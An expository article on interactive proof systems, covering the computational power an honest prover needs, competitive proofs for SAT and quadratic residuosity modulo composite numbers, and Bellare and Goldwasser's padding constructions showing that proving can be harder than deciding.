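# How much computational power a prover needs to convince a verifier, and why proving can be harder than deciding

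## Deciding, proving, and the least power a prover can have

An interactive proof is a conversation in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true. The verifier has limited computing power and no reason to trust the prover, so it asks questions, some of them random, and accepts the statement only if the answers pass its checks. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory computational problems take, have since worked out exactly which statements such a verifier can check.

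Early theory limited only the verifier. "It does not matter how long must the prover compute," Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wrote (quoted in Arora and Barak, *Computational Complexity*, 2007). That position is sensible when the question is what a verifier can check in principle, but it is less helpful to someone who has to supply the prover. A powerful computer may find the answer to a hard question in an hour and still have no feasible way to prove to a weaker machine that the answer is right. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) models the prover as an AI and the verifier as a human, and it keeps the prover's running time feasible because even a powerful AI has finite computing resources. In such settings, the Important question is how much computation it takes to prove an answer compared with finding it.

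### Languages and classes

Complexity theorists state yes-or-no problems as languages, which are sets of strings. One example is the set of all digit strings that represent prime numbers. To decide a language is to determine, for any given string, whether it belongs to the language. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or 5n³, and complexity theorists treat such algorithms as feasible. Exponential functions such as 2ⁿ eventually overtake every polynomial. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

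One small formula can illustrate the main classes of languages. Take three variables x, y and z, each either true (1) or false (0), and the formula

(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z).

Each bracket is a clause, and an assignment of values satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true.

P is the class of languages that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time. Checking whether a given assignment satisfies a given formula is in P, because a program only has to substitute the values and evaluate the formula. For example, the assignment x = 0, y = 1, z = 1 satisfies the formula, but x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 fails on the second clause.

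A language is in NP if every member has a witness, a string that lets a verifier confirm membership in polynomial time without interaction. The standard example is SAT, the set of satisfiable formulas. The formula above belongs to SAT, and 0,1,1 is a witness. The definition doesn't limit how hard a witness can be to find, and every known algorithm for SAT takes exponential time on its worst inputs.

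In coNP, the strings outside the language are the ones with witnesses. The set of unsatisfiable formulas is an example. Adding the clause (not y or not z) to the formula above makes it unsatisfiable, because the first two clauses force y to be 1, the third then forces z to be 1, and the new clause forbids that combination. This explanation is short, but for unsatisfiable formulas in general, nobody knows of a short string that would confirm that all 2ⁿ assignments fail, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists.

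The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of problems of counting witnesses. The original formula has two satisfying assignments, 0,1,1 and 1,1,1, so its count is 2. #P contains functions, not languages, but we can turn the counting problem into a language by taking the set of all pairs of a formula and its correct count. Anyone who can count satisfying assignments can also decide whether there are any.

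PSPACE is the class of languages that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The standard example is the set of true quantified formulas, which mix "for every" with "there exists". For example, "for every x there exist y and z that satisfy the formula" is true, because y = z = 1 works for both values of x, but "for every y there exist x and z that satisfy the formula" is false, because no values of x and z work when y = 0. PSPACE contains P, NP and coNP, and polynomial memory is also enough to solve the counting problems in #P.

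Complete languages are the hardest in their class. A language L in NP is NP-complete if every NP language has a polynomial-time translation that turns its membership questions into membership questions about L. SAT is NP-complete, the unsatisfiable formulas are complete for coNP in the same sense, and the true quantified formulas are complete for PSPACE.

### What an interactive proof guarantees

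Arora and Barak give an everyday example. Marla claims that she can tell Coke from Pepsi by taste, and Arthur doubts it. While Marla's back is turned, Arthur pours the two drinks into unmarked cups in a random order. Marla then tastes both and names them. They repeat this for a total of 50 rounds. If Marla can't taste the difference, she has a one in two chance of guessing right in each round, and a one in 2⁵⁰ chance, or about one in 10¹⁵, of guessing right in all 50. If she is right every time, Arthur is convinced, even if he can't taste the difference himself.

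The formal definition has the same shape. An interactive proof for a language L consists of a randomised polynomial-time verifier and a strategy for the honest prover, the party who follows the protocol when the claim is true. The two exchange at most polynomially many messages about a string that they both see, and the verifier then accepts or rejects. Two conditions must hold:

- Completeness: if the string is in L, the verifier accepts with probability at least 2/3 when it talks to the honest prover.
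- Soundness: if the string is not in L, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever strategy the prover uses.

The numbers 2/3 and 1/3 are arbitrary, because the parties can repeat the conversation with fresh coin tosses and take the majority outcome. A hundred repetitions bring the chance of a wrong majority below 0.5%.

The verifier's coins are essential here. If the verifier were deterministic, the prover could predict every question, write down the conversation in advance and send it as a single message. The transcript would be a witness, and Arora and Barak show that proofs of this kind cover exactly the languages in NP. With coins, interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE. Adi Shamir completed the proof of this theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, by extending a technique of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, now called the sum-check protocol.

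Soundness must hold against every cheating prover, even one with unlimited computing power, while completeness concerns only the honest prover. The computing power needed to prove a language means the power the honest prover needs. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Proof Systems* points out that limiting the two kinds of prover has opposite effects. Limiting the honest prover's power makes a proof system a stronger result, because a weaker prover can convince the verifier, who is as well protected as before. Limiting the cheating provers makes the result weaker, because the verifier is then safe only if the limit actually holds. Cryptographers accept this weaker guarantee in systems they call arguments, which are sound only against cheating provers with limited computing power.

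### The floor and the ceiling

How little power can an honest prover get by with? It must at least be able to decide the language. Suppose that someone has a program for the honest prover. The verifier is itself a fast program, so this person can run the two on one machine, pass the messages back and forth, and see whether the verifier accepts. On a string in L it accepts with probability at least 2/3, by completeness. On a string outside L the prover's program may well produce nonsense, since the protocol never specified what it should do there. But sending nonsense is also a strategy, and soundness covers every strategy, so the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3. (If the program runs for longer than it ever needs on members of that length, one stops it and counts a rejection.) Repeating the experiment and taking the majority gives a procedure that decides L with a small chance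 of error, and its cost obeys

cost of deciding ≤ number of repetitions × (cost of the honest prover + cost of the verifier).

The verifier runs in polynomial time, and the number of repetitions is also polynomial. Proving can therefore never take much less computation than deciding, provided that "deciding" includes randomised procedures that occasionally err.

The inequality implies that if the honest prover runs in polynomial time, the language lies in BPP, the class of languages that randomised polynomial-time algorithms decide with a bounded chance of error. The survey *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* notes that a polynomial-time verifier could then check membership on its own, so such an interactive proof is useful only if the verifier runs much faster than that check, for instance in nearly linear time. For harder languages, the inequality makes efficient honest provers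 unlikely. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that a polynomial-time honest prover for any coNP-complete language would put all of NP inside BPP, which few researchers think possible.

For every verifier, there is also a prover that works in polynomial space and does as well as an unlimited one. At any point in the conversation, the prover's best reply is the one that leaves the largest number of the verifier's possible coin sequences leading to acceptance, counting only sequences that fit the conversation so far and assuming the prover plays its best afterwards. A program can find this reply by trying every reply against every coin sequence and looking ahead to the end of the conversation. The search takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, because the program can reuse the same memory for each branch.

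Nobody has proved that the lower and upper bounds on the honest prover's power differ. If P equalled PSPACE, which has not been ruled out, every honest prover could run in polynomial time. Any claim that an honest prover in a system of this kind needs more than polynomial time therefore rests on an unproved assumption, however plausible.

### Is the power to decide enough?

Every honest prover must be able to decide its language. In *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser (1994) asked whether this ability is also enough to prove membership. They call an interactive proof for a language L competitive if its honest prover runs in randomised polynomial time given only an oracle for L, an imagined subroutine that answers membership questions about L in one step. The proof must still be sound against cheating provers of any power.

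A competitive prover can settle whether the disputed string is in the language with one query to its oracle, so its remaining work is to convince the verifier. The oracle's answer about that string helps little, because it is a single bit that the verifier has no reason to believe. The prover has to get the information it needs for the proof by asking the oracle about other strings.

This works for SAT. The honest prover needs a satisfying assignment to send, and *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility* (Hadzilacos, 2025) describes how to extract one from an oracle that only answers yes or no. The procedure goes through the variables in order, setting each to 0 and asking the oracle whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable. If the answer is yes, it keeps the 0; otherwise, it sets the variable to 1.

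The oracle has confirmed that the formula from before, (x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z), is satisfiable.

1. Can x be 0? The first clause shrinks to y, the second is true, and the formula becomes (y) and (not y or z). Setting y = z = 1 satisfies it, so the oracle answers yes and x stays at 0.
2. Can y be 0 as well? The clause y is now false, so the oracle answers no. The procedure sets y to 1, and what remains is the single clause z.
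3. Can z be 0? That clause would be false, so the oracle answers no, and the procedure sets z to 1.

The answers yes, no, no yield the witness 0,1,1. The prover sends it to the verifier, which substitutes the values and confirms that all three clauses hold.

The method works because the formula stays satisfiable after every step. If the oracle answers "no" for the value 0, the prover can set the variable to 1 without asking again, since one of the two values must work. With n variables, the procedure calls the oracle n + 1 times, including the first call about the whole formula, and Hadzilacos bounds the total running time by a constant times the square of the formula's length. If a program replaces the oracle, proving that a formula of 1,000 variables is satisfiable takes at most 1,001 runs of that program. If the program makes mistakes, the prover may end up with an assignment that fails,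 but the verifier checks it against the original formula and will reject it.

The same approach works for every NP-complete language L. Whether a string has a witness that begins with 0 is itself a question in NP, so a polynomial-time translation turns it into a membership question about L, which the oracle answers. The prover then asks about the second bit, and so on until the witness is complete. When L is in NP but not NP-complete, this argument fails because there may be no such translation. Any language in NP that is harder to prove than to decide therefore cannot be NP-complete. Bellare and Goldwasser constructed languages in NP that are harder to prove than to decide, under an assumption about much larger time classes.

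Hadzilacos mentions composite numbers, those with a factor other than 1 and themselves. Proving that a number is composite is no harder than deciding whether it is, because a polynomial-time algorithm recognises composites and the verifier can run it without help. Finding the factors may be harder, since nobody knows how to do it in polynomial time and much of cryptography depends on this being infeasible. But factors are only one kind of witness for compositeness, and an empty string also works because the verifier can decide alone. Bellare and Goldwasser define their terms accordingly. In their sense, finding a witness is no harder than deciding if a polynomial-time program with the oracle can find witnesses of some kind. A language fails the test only if no such program can find witnesses of any kind.

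Proving that a formula is unsatisfiable may take more power than proving that one is satisfiable, even though deciding the two languages takes the same power. An oracle for satisfiable formulas also decides unsatisfiable ones, since the user only has to reverse its answers. But in every interactive proof for a coNP-complete language that Bellare and Goldwasser knew of, the honest prover had to do more than decide the language.

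### Three yardsticks for the prover

Competitive proofs measure the honest prover against an oracle for the language it is proving. This suits the question of whether proving is harder than deciding, because it leaves out the difficulty of deciding. Without the oracle, a competitive prover for SAT may still need exponential time if no fast algorithm for SAT exists.

An absolute yardstick measures the prover's power by a class that is sufficient for it, however hard the language is to decide. Bellare and Goldwasser describe most earlier work on provers in these terms. Shamir's theorem implies that polynomial-space provers suffice for every language in PSPACE, and the protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan shows that a polynomial-time prover with a #P oracle suffices for every language in coNP. For a PSPACE-complete language, the absolute and comparative yardsticks give the same result.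 The best prover works in polynomial space, so each bit of its next message is the answer to a PSPACE question, which can be translated into a question for an oracle for the language. For coNP the two yardsticks give different results, because counting satisfying assignments seems to be much harder than deciding whether any exist.

The remaining measure compares the prover's running time with that of a particular algorithm, input by input. Czerner and colleagues call an interactive proof competitive with an algorithm if, on every input x of length n, the honest prover's running time is at most T(x) multiplied by a polynomial in n, where T(x) is the algorithm's running time on x. We can call such a proof solver-competitive to distinguish it from Bellare and Goldwasser's notion. The definition addresses a practical defect in the textbook protocols for unsatisfiable formulas, whose honest provers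 typically build the complete truth table. If a formula with 100 variables contains both the clause (x) and the clause (not x), a solver can find the contradiction at once. But the truth table has 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and a prover that builds it takes exponential time even on the easiest inputs.

*Probabilistic Proof Systems* lists a similar measure, time polynomial in the deterministic complexity of the language, but it applies to the language as a whole and doesn't account for easy inputs. The chapter also lists a notion from cryptography, in which the prover is given a witness and then only has to run in polynomial time. This leaves out the work of finding the witness, which is often the larger part.

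Even for SAT, it matters whether we count oracle calls or running time. An oracle answers every question in one step, however hard, so the procedure above can fix x to 0 and ask again without risking a long wait. A real solver may quickly find an assignment with x = 1 and then run for days on the formula with x = 0, in which case the n + 1 calls take far longer than the original decision did. In practice, solvers normally output the satisfying assignment along with the answer "satisfiable", so the prover can send that assignment to the verifier without making the extra calls.

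## Squares modulo a composite number

A prover can find a witness for a satisfiable formula using an oracle that only decides whether formulas are satisfiable. The language of pairs (x, N) in which x is a square modulo N is also in NP, so each pair in it has a short witness, but nobody knows how to find one using only an oracle that decides the language. In every known proof that x is a square, the honest prover needs more than the power to decide the language. That power is enough to prove that x is not a square.

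### Squares and non-squares

Working modulo N means keeping only the remainder after division by N. Modulo 15, for example, 7² = 49 becomes 4. A number x is a quadratic residue modulo N, or a square for short, if some number y satisfies y² = x modulo N. Both x and y must have no factor in common with N. The numbers below 15 that have no factor in common with 15 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14. Squaring 1, 4, 11 or 14 gives 1, and squaring 2, 7, 8 or 13 gives 4. The squares modulo 15 are therefore 1 and 4, with four roots each, and the other six numbers in the list are non-squares.

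If N is a product of distinct odd primes, x is a square modulo N exactly when it is a square modulo each of the primes. This sorts the eight numbers into four residue classes of equal size:

| Numbers | Modulo 3 | Modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | square | square |
| 2, 8 | non-square | non-square |
| 7, 13 | square | non-square |
| 11, 14 | non-square | square |

Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can decide quickly whether x is a square by testing it modulo each prime. Anyone who doesn't can still use a partial test, the Jacobi symbol, which is +1 if x is a non-square modulo an even number of the primes and −1 if that number is odd. Jeřábek (2012), in *Integer factoring and modular square roots*, gives a short algorithm that computes the symbol without factoring N. A symbol of −1 shows that x is a non-square, which rules out 7, 11, 13 and 14. But the non-squares 2 and 8 have the symbol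 +1, just as the squares 1 and 4 do, because 2 and 8 are non-squares modulo both primes.

The hard inputs are the numbers with Jacobi symbol +1. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff knew of no better way to decide whether such a number is a square modulo N than to factor N first. Nobody has since published a polynomial-time algorithm for either task on ordinary computers.

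### Proving that a number is not a square

The obvious witness that x is a non-square is the list of N's prime factors, since the verifier can then test x modulo each of them. To supply it, the prover has to factor N. Goldwasser and colleagues give an interactive proof that avoids this. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier picks a random r and secretly tosses a coin. It sends r² modulo N if the coin shows heads and x·r² modulo N if it shows tails.
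2. The prover replies "heads" or "tails".
3. The verifier compares the reply with its coin and rejects the claim if they differ.

If the prover gets through k rounds, the verifier accepts.

If N = 15 and x = 2, the verifier sends 1 or 4 after heads, and 2 or 8 after tails. For example, if it picks r = 7 and tosses tails, it sends 2·49 = 98, which is 8 modulo 15. The honest prover asks its oracle whether 8 is a square, gets the answer "no" and replies "tails".

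The honest prover needs only one oracle call per round. The number r² is always a square. If x is a non-square, then x·r² is also a non-square, because if x·r² were equal to z², x would be the square of z/r. (Division by r is possible modulo N because r and N have no common factor.) So when the prover's claim that x is a non-square is true, the prover can tell from the oracle's answer how the coin landed, and it is right every time. The proof is therefore competitive, meaning that its honest prover runs in polynomial time given an oracle for the language.

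Suppose a cheating prover claims that 4 is a non-square modulo 15. After heads, the verifier sends 1 or 4 with equal probability. After tails, it multiplies one of these by 4, which again gives 1 or 4 with equal probability. The message contains no information about the coin, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. The same holds for every N. All squares have the same number of roots, so r² is equally likely to be any of the squares, and multiplying by a square x only rearranges them. A cheater therefore passes k rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for k = 20.

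The test works like Marla's two unmarked cups. It depends on the prover not seeing the coin. The proof for non-isomorphic graphs, discussed later, depends on this too.

If a real program takes the oracle's place, it may well have to factor N to answer the questions. Any such factoring is part of the work of deciding, and the proof adds only k more decisions modulo the same N. Each of these takes little computation once the program has the factors.

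### Proving that a number is a square

If x is a square, the hidden coin doesn't help the prover show it, because even an honest prover can't tell the two kinds of message apart. The natural witness is a square root. For example, to prove that 4 is a square modulo 15, the prover can send 2, and the verifier squares it.

The bit-by-bit method for SAT doesn't work here, because nobody knows how to turn questions about the bits of a square root into questions about which numbers are squares.

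Finding square roots modulo N is as hard as factoring N, up to polynomial factors and the use of randomness. The lecture notes *Discrete Square Roots* state that a polynomial-time algorithm finds the roots once the prime factors of N are known. Michael Rabin proved the converse. Someone with a program that finds square roots modulo N can pick a random a, give the program a², and get back a root b. Since a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) is a multiple of N, a − b shares a proper factor with N unless b equals a or −a modulo N. For example, with N = 15 and a = 2, the program receives 4. If it returns 7, the difference from 2 is 5, which shares the factor 5 with 15. If it returns 8, the difference is 6, which shares the factor 3. If it returns 2 or 13 (which is −2 modulo 15), the attempt fails.

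The program receives only a², which does not determine which root its user started from, so each attempt succeeds with probability at least one half. Jeřábek points out that this argument needs the program to work independently of the user's random choices. A root-finder with access to a could always return a itself, which would never yield a factor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a proof in which the prover convinces the verifier that x is a square without sending a root of x. The prover sends a random square u, and the verifier tosses a coin and asks for a root of either u or u·x. If x is a non-square, u and u·x can't both be squares, so a cheating prover fails each round with probability at least one half. To prove that 4 is a square modulo 15, the prover might pick 7 and send u = 7² = 4. If the verifier asks for a root of u, the prover sends 7. If it asks for a root of u·x = 16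 = 1, the prover multiplies 7 by 2, a root of x, and sends 14.

This protocol is designed to keep the root secret, and the prover still needs as much power as before. Someone with a program for the honest prover could run it twice with the same u, once for each question, and divide the second answer by the first. In the example, 14 divided by 7 is 2, the root of x. So if a polynomial-time prover could carry out this protocol with only an oracle for squareness, that oracle would be enough to find roots in polynomial time and, by Rabin's argument, to factor.

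According to Bellare and Goldwasser, every known interactive proof that x is a square modulo N, for general N, requires a prover who can factor N. Nobody knows whether an oracle for squareness is enough to factor N. Proving that x is a square may therefore be harder than deciding whether it is, but so far this is only a gap that nobody has closed.

### What a proof of the gap would imply

Suppose factoring reduces to deciding squareness, so that a polynomial-time algorithm with the oracle could factor any N. The honest prover could then factor N, compute a square root of x and send it, and the proof would be competitive. Bellare and Goldwasser conclude that showing the language of squares has no competitive proof would also show that factoring does not reduce to deciding squareness.

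Ruling out every competitive proof would also show that factoring takes more than polynomial time, and hence that P differs from NP. If factoring had a polynomial-time algorithm, the verifier could decide squareness on its own, and a trivial competitive proof would exist.

Goldwasser and colleagues mention a conjecture that factoring and deciding squareness take the same amount of time. Itoh, Hoshi and Tsujii (1994), in *A Low Communication Competitive Interactive Proof System for Promised Quadratic Residuosity*, report that squares are widely believed to have no competitive proof, which would mean that factoring doesn't reduce to deciding squareness. The two views can both be right, since two problems may take the same amount of time even if an oracle for one doesn't help solve the other. But if these two problems are equally hard because each reduces to the other, then squares would have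 a competitive proof.

Jager and Schwenk (2012) proved that deciding squareness is equivalent to factoring, but only for generic ring algorithms, which do arithmetic modulo N without using how the numbers are written. We can conclude little from this about an oracle, whose answers may come from any kind of program. The result is also weak evidence about hardness in general. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Analysis of Cryptographic Assumptions in the Generic Ring Model*, showed that computing the Jacobi symbol is also as hard as factoring for generic algorithms, although ordinary programs compute it quickly.

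### Moduli with few prime factors

Bellare and Goldwasser found a competitive proof when N is a product of a fixed number of distinct odd primes. They replace the claim that x is a square with several claims that other numbers are non-squares, which the hidden-coin protocol can prove.

The replacement uses the residue classes. Two numbers belong to the same class exactly when their product is a square modulo N. With s primes there are 2ˢ classes, one of which contains the squares. A representative vector is a list of 2ˢ − 1 non-squares in which the product of any two is also a non-square. No two entries share a class, so the list has exactly one entry from each class of non-squares. If x times each entry is a non-square, then x belongs to none of those classes and must be a square.

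For N = 15 there are three classes of non-squares, and (11, 7, 2) is a representative vector. All three entries are non-squares, and so are their pairwise products, 11·7 = 2, 11·2 = 7 and 7·2 = 14. To test x = 4, we multiply it by each entry, which gives 4·11 = 14, 4·7 = 13 and 4·2 = 8. These are all non-squares, so 4 is a square. For x = 14, the first product is 14·11 = 154 = 4, which is a square, so 14 is in the same class as 11 and is a non-square.

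In the protocol, the prover draws random vectors, tests them with its oracle until it finds a representative one, and sends that one to the verifier. The prover then uses the hidden-coin protocol to prove that every entry, every product of two entries and every product of x with an entry is a non-square. For two primes, there are nine such claims. If x is a non-square, at least one of them is false, whatever vector the prover sent. With two rounds for each claim, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/4.

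The honest prover needs only the oracle and polynomial time, even though nobody knows how to use that oracle to factor a product of two primes. So although all known proofs for general N rely on factoring, this is not strong evidence that every proof must.

The verifier has to know in advance how many prime factors N has. Suppose it expects two but N is 3·5·7 = 105, which has seven classes of non-squares. A cheater could send three entries from different classes and choose x from a fourth, and every check would succeed even though x is a non-square. Bellare and Goldwasser therefore state their result as a promise problem, in which the input is guaranteed to have the right form and the oracle has to be correct only on such inputs. They note that the number of primes may itself be hard to prove competitively.

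### Why the cost grows with the number of primes

Each additional prime doubles the number of classes, and the time Bellare and Goldwasser's method takes to find a vector grows even faster. With t = 2ˢ classes, a random list of t − 1 numbers is representative with probability (t − 1)!/tᵗ⁻¹. For two primes this is 3/32, so the prover needs about eleven attempts on average. The probability falls to about 1 in 416 for three primes, 1 in 880,000 for four, and 1 in 5.6 trillion for five. The prover's time stays polynomial only if the number of primes is constant or grows at most like log log |N|, where |N| is the length of N in bits.

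Itoh and colleagues raised this limit to a constant times log |N|. Their prover sends a much shorter list, which they call a dominant vector, with one entry per prime. The entries are chosen so that no product of one or more different entries is a square. Modulo 15, the pair (11, 7) is dominant, and the product of its entries, 11·7 = 2, is the third entry of the earlier vector. A random list is dominant with probability above 2/7 however many primes there are, so a few attempts are usually enough.

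The verifier then runs two tests with hidden choices. In the first, it multiplies together a secret selection of the entries and a random square, and the prover must name the selection. If the list isn't dominant, different selections lead to the same class, and the prover has to guess. The second test is the same, except that the verifier also multiplies by x if a secret coin shows heads. If x is a square, this doesn't change the class, and the prover can still name the selection. If x is a non-square, multiplying by it changes the class. With N = 15 and x = 14, a square might come from selecting nothing after tails or from selecting 11 after heads, and a cheating prover can't tell which.

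The verifier sends two numbers in each test, four in all, however many prime factors N has. In Bellare and Goldwasser's protocol, it would send about a million numbers for a modulus with ten prime factors.

But the prover still has to find the right class among 2ˢ, and Itoh and colleagues' method may need an oracle call for each. A product of 100 primes of 1,000 bits each is about 100,000 bits long but has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, residue classes. For such numbers, the shorter list reduces communication, but the honest prover's work is still infeasible.

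The general case still appears to be open. Itoh and colleagues described it as unsolved, and no solution seems to have been published since. Bellare and Goldwasser considered it the most interesting question their work left open. They also asked whether a competitive proof for squares would imply that factoring reduces to deciding squareness. If it would, the general problem would have a competitive proof only if the simplest proof, in which the prover factors N and sends the factors, were already competitive.

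## Languages in NP built so that proving is harder than deciding

Nobody has yet shown that proving a number is a square modulo N is harder than deciding whether it is one, and doing so would also show that P differs from NP. Bellare and Goldwasser instead assume that two much larger complexity classes differ, and construct a language in NP whose witnesses no polynomial-time prover can find, even with an oracle for the language. Under a somewhat stronger assumption, they construct a language in NP that has no competitive interactive proof.

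### One language, many kinds of witness

The factors of a composite number are witnesses that it is composite, and they seem hard to find, but other kinds of witness are easy to find. One easy kind comes from Fermat's little theorem, which says that if N is prime, then aᴺ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by N for every a from 1 to N − 1. Since 2¹⁴ leaves remainder 4 when divided by 15, the number 2 is a witness that 15 is composite, although knowing this doesn't give its factors, 3 and 5. Every composite number has witnesses of this kind, and for most composite numbers a few random guesses will find one.

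Bellare and Goldwasser use the term NP-relation for a polynomial-time test ρ(x, w) that a verifier uses to recognise a witness w for x. The test accepts only strings w whose length is at most polynomial in the length of x. The language that ρ defines is the set of all x for which some w passes the test. Every language in NP has many relations that define it.

For some relations, finding a witness is much harder than deciding whether one exists. For example, let the witness for a whole number N be its list of prime factors. The verifier checks that each factor is prime and that their product is N. Every whole number above 1 has such a list, so the language is the set of whole numbers above 1. An oracle for this language answers "yes" for every such number, which doesn't help with factoring.

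Leslie Valiant appears to have been the first to show, in a 1974 report, that search can be harder than decision in this sense. He assumed that P differs from NP ∩ coNP, the class of languages in which both members and non-members have witnesses. His relation, too, defined a trivial language, the set of all strings. The blog post *Search versus Decision* (Computational Complexity, 2019) gives Nash equilibria as a natural example. These are combinations of strategies in a game from which no player gains by deviating alone. They always exist, but finding one seems to be hard.

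Fortnow (2025), in *Search versus Decision for S_2^P*, found a similar contrast in a larger class. In S₂ᴾ, two rivals each send the verifier one string. If x is in the language, the first rival has a string that wins whatever the second sends. Otherwise, the second has a string that wins whatever the first sends. A randomised polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle can decide which rival has the winning string. Finding that string is as hard as any search problem that always has a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time with an NP oracle. If search reduced to decision for S₂ᴾ, such randomised algorithms could decide every language whose members and non-members both have witnesses that can be checked in polynomial time with an NP oracle. That would be close to a failure of Valiant's assumption one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

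In 1976, Allan Borodin and Alan Demers strengthened Valiant's result. Under the same assumption, they found a relation for which search does not reduce to decision even though its language lies outside P. But another relation might define the same language and have witnesses that are easy to find with an oracle for that language. Bellare and Goldwasser point out that all the earlier results concern individual relations. Their own definition requires search to be hard for every relation that defines the language, because an honest prover can use whichever kind of witness is easiest to find.

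A small change to the language can close the gap between proving and deciding. The lecture notes *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) consider the language of pairs (N, b) where N has a factor between 2 and b. With an oracle for this language, a prover can factor N by binary search. For N = 91, it asks whether there is a factor between 2 and 9 (yes), then lowers the upper limit to 5 (no), raises it to 7 (yes) and tries 6 (no), which shows that 7 is a factor. Each answer roughly halves the range, so the number of questions grows only with the number of digits. Factoring is therefore no harder than deciding this language, while an oracle for compositeness gives no comparable help.

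### Padding strings until few could be members

The construction starts with two double-exponential time classes, EE and NEE. EE contains the languages that an algorithm can decide in at most 2^(c·2ⁿ) steps on inputs of length n, for some constant c. NEE contains the languages whose members have witnesses that a verifier can check within such a bound, so NEE is to EE as NP is to P. With c = 1, the bound is about 4.3 billion steps for a 5-bit input and about 10³⁰⁸ steps for a 10-bit input.

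Suppose that EE differs from NEE, and let L₀ be a language in NEE but not in EE. For example, let each k-bit string y describe a program and its input, where the program may guess bits as it runs. L₀ can be the set of strings y for which some sequence of guesses makes the program accept within 2^(2ᵏ) steps. This language is among the hardest in NEE, so by our assumption it is not in EE.

Bellare and Goldwasser pad each member y of L₀ with zeros to length 2^(2ᵏ), where k is the length of y. The padded strings form the language L.

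Padding doesn't change the question, but it gives the verifier and the prover much more time, because their time limits depend on the length of the input. If n = 2^(2ᵏ) is the padded length, checking a witness for y takes 2^(c·2ᵏ) = nᶜ steps, which is polynomial in n, so L is in NP. An algorithm that decided L in nᵈ steps would decide L₀ in about 2^(d·2ᵏ) steps, which would put L₀ in EE. Since L₀ is not in EE, L is not in P.

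The padding also leaves very few strings that could be members of L. A member must have length 2^(2ᵏ) for some k, and every bit after the first k must be zero. The candidates are the strings of this form, and anyone can test whether a string is a candidate without knowing whether it belongs to L.

| k | Padded length | Candidates of this length | Candidates up to this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
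| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 | 31 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 32 | 63 |

### Trying every pattern of answers

For strings of up to 65,536 bits, an oracle for L can supply at most 31 bits of information that a program couldn't compute without it. The proof removes the oracle by having a program try all possible values of these bits.

Suppose that some polynomial-time program W, given an oracle for L, finds a witness for every member of L. The following procedure then decides whether a string x is in L without any oracle:

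1. Run W on x. If W asks about a string that is not a candidate, answer "no", which is always correct.
2. If W asks about a candidate, split the computation into two copies. One continues with the answer "yes", the other with "no". If W repeats a question, repeat the earlier answer.
3. When all copies have finished, test each of their outputs with the verifier. Accept x if any output is a witness.

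The procedure is correct. If x is in L, one of the copies has received only true answers and must output a witness. If x is not in L, it has no witness, so every output fails the test, no matter what answers the copies received.

It is also fast. If W queries only strings of up to 65,536 bits, each path has at most 31 splits, so there are at most 2³¹ copies (about 2.1 billion), which is half of 65,536². In general, there are fewer than 2·log₂ m candidates up to length m, and hence fewer than m² copies. W may query strings longer than x, but only polynomially longer, since it has to write them down. For example, if x has 65,536 bits and W queries strings of up to 65,536² bits, there are 63 candidates and fewer than 65,536⁴ copies.

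The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so L would be in P. But L is not in P, so no such program W exists. The argument does not depend on the form of the witnesses, so it applies to every relation that defines L. This proves Bellare and Goldwasser's first theorem, that if EE differs from NEE, then search does not reduce to decision for some language in NP.

It matters that a program can recognise the candidates. If we knew only that at most ten of the thousand strings W asks about are members, there would be more than 10²³ possible patterns of yes and no answers. If we can identify ten candidates in advance, there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

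### Adding interaction and randomness

Interaction can let a prover convince the verifier without finding a witness, as in the proof for non-squares modulo N. So a competitive interactive proof for L might still exist, even though nobody can find witnesses for L using an oracle for L.

Bellare and Goldwasser's second theorem rules this out under a different assumption. Let BPEE be the class of languages that randomised algorithms decide in double-exponential time with a bounded chance of error. If NEE is not contained in BPEE, some language in NP has no competitive interactive proof. Every language in EE is in BPEE, so this assumption implies that EE differs from NEE.

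The construction is the same, except that L₀ now lies in NEE but outside BPEE, which places the padded language L in NP but outside BPP. Suppose L has a competitive interactive proof. Its honest prover and verifier are both fast apart from the oracle queries, so one machine can run both. The machine splits the computation into copies whenever the prover queries the oracle about a candidate, and accepts x if the verifier accepts in at least one copy.

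If x is in L, the copy with the true answers accepts with probability at least 2/3. If x is not in L, every copy runs the prover's program with some mixture of true and false answers. Each mixture is a cheating strategy, so by soundness the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3 in each copy. This bound is too weak when there may be 2³¹ copies, since some 700 million could accept by mistake. With witnesses, the procedure could test each output and discard the wrong ones. An accepting conversation can't be tested this way, because it looks the same whether the claim was true or a cheating prover got lucky.

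The error therefore has to be tiny before the splitting begins. Repeating the conversation with fresh coins a number of times proportional to n, and taking the majority outcome, reduces the chance of error to 2⁻ⁿ. For an x of 65,536 bits outside L, the probability that any of 2³¹ copies accepts is then at most 2³¹ × 2⁻⁶⁵⁵³⁶ = 2⁻⁶⁵⁵⁰⁵. The repetitions take more time, but the oracle queries are no longer than before, so the list of candidates and the limit on the number of copies stay the same. The procedure thus decides L in randomised polynomial time, which contradicts L being outside BPP.

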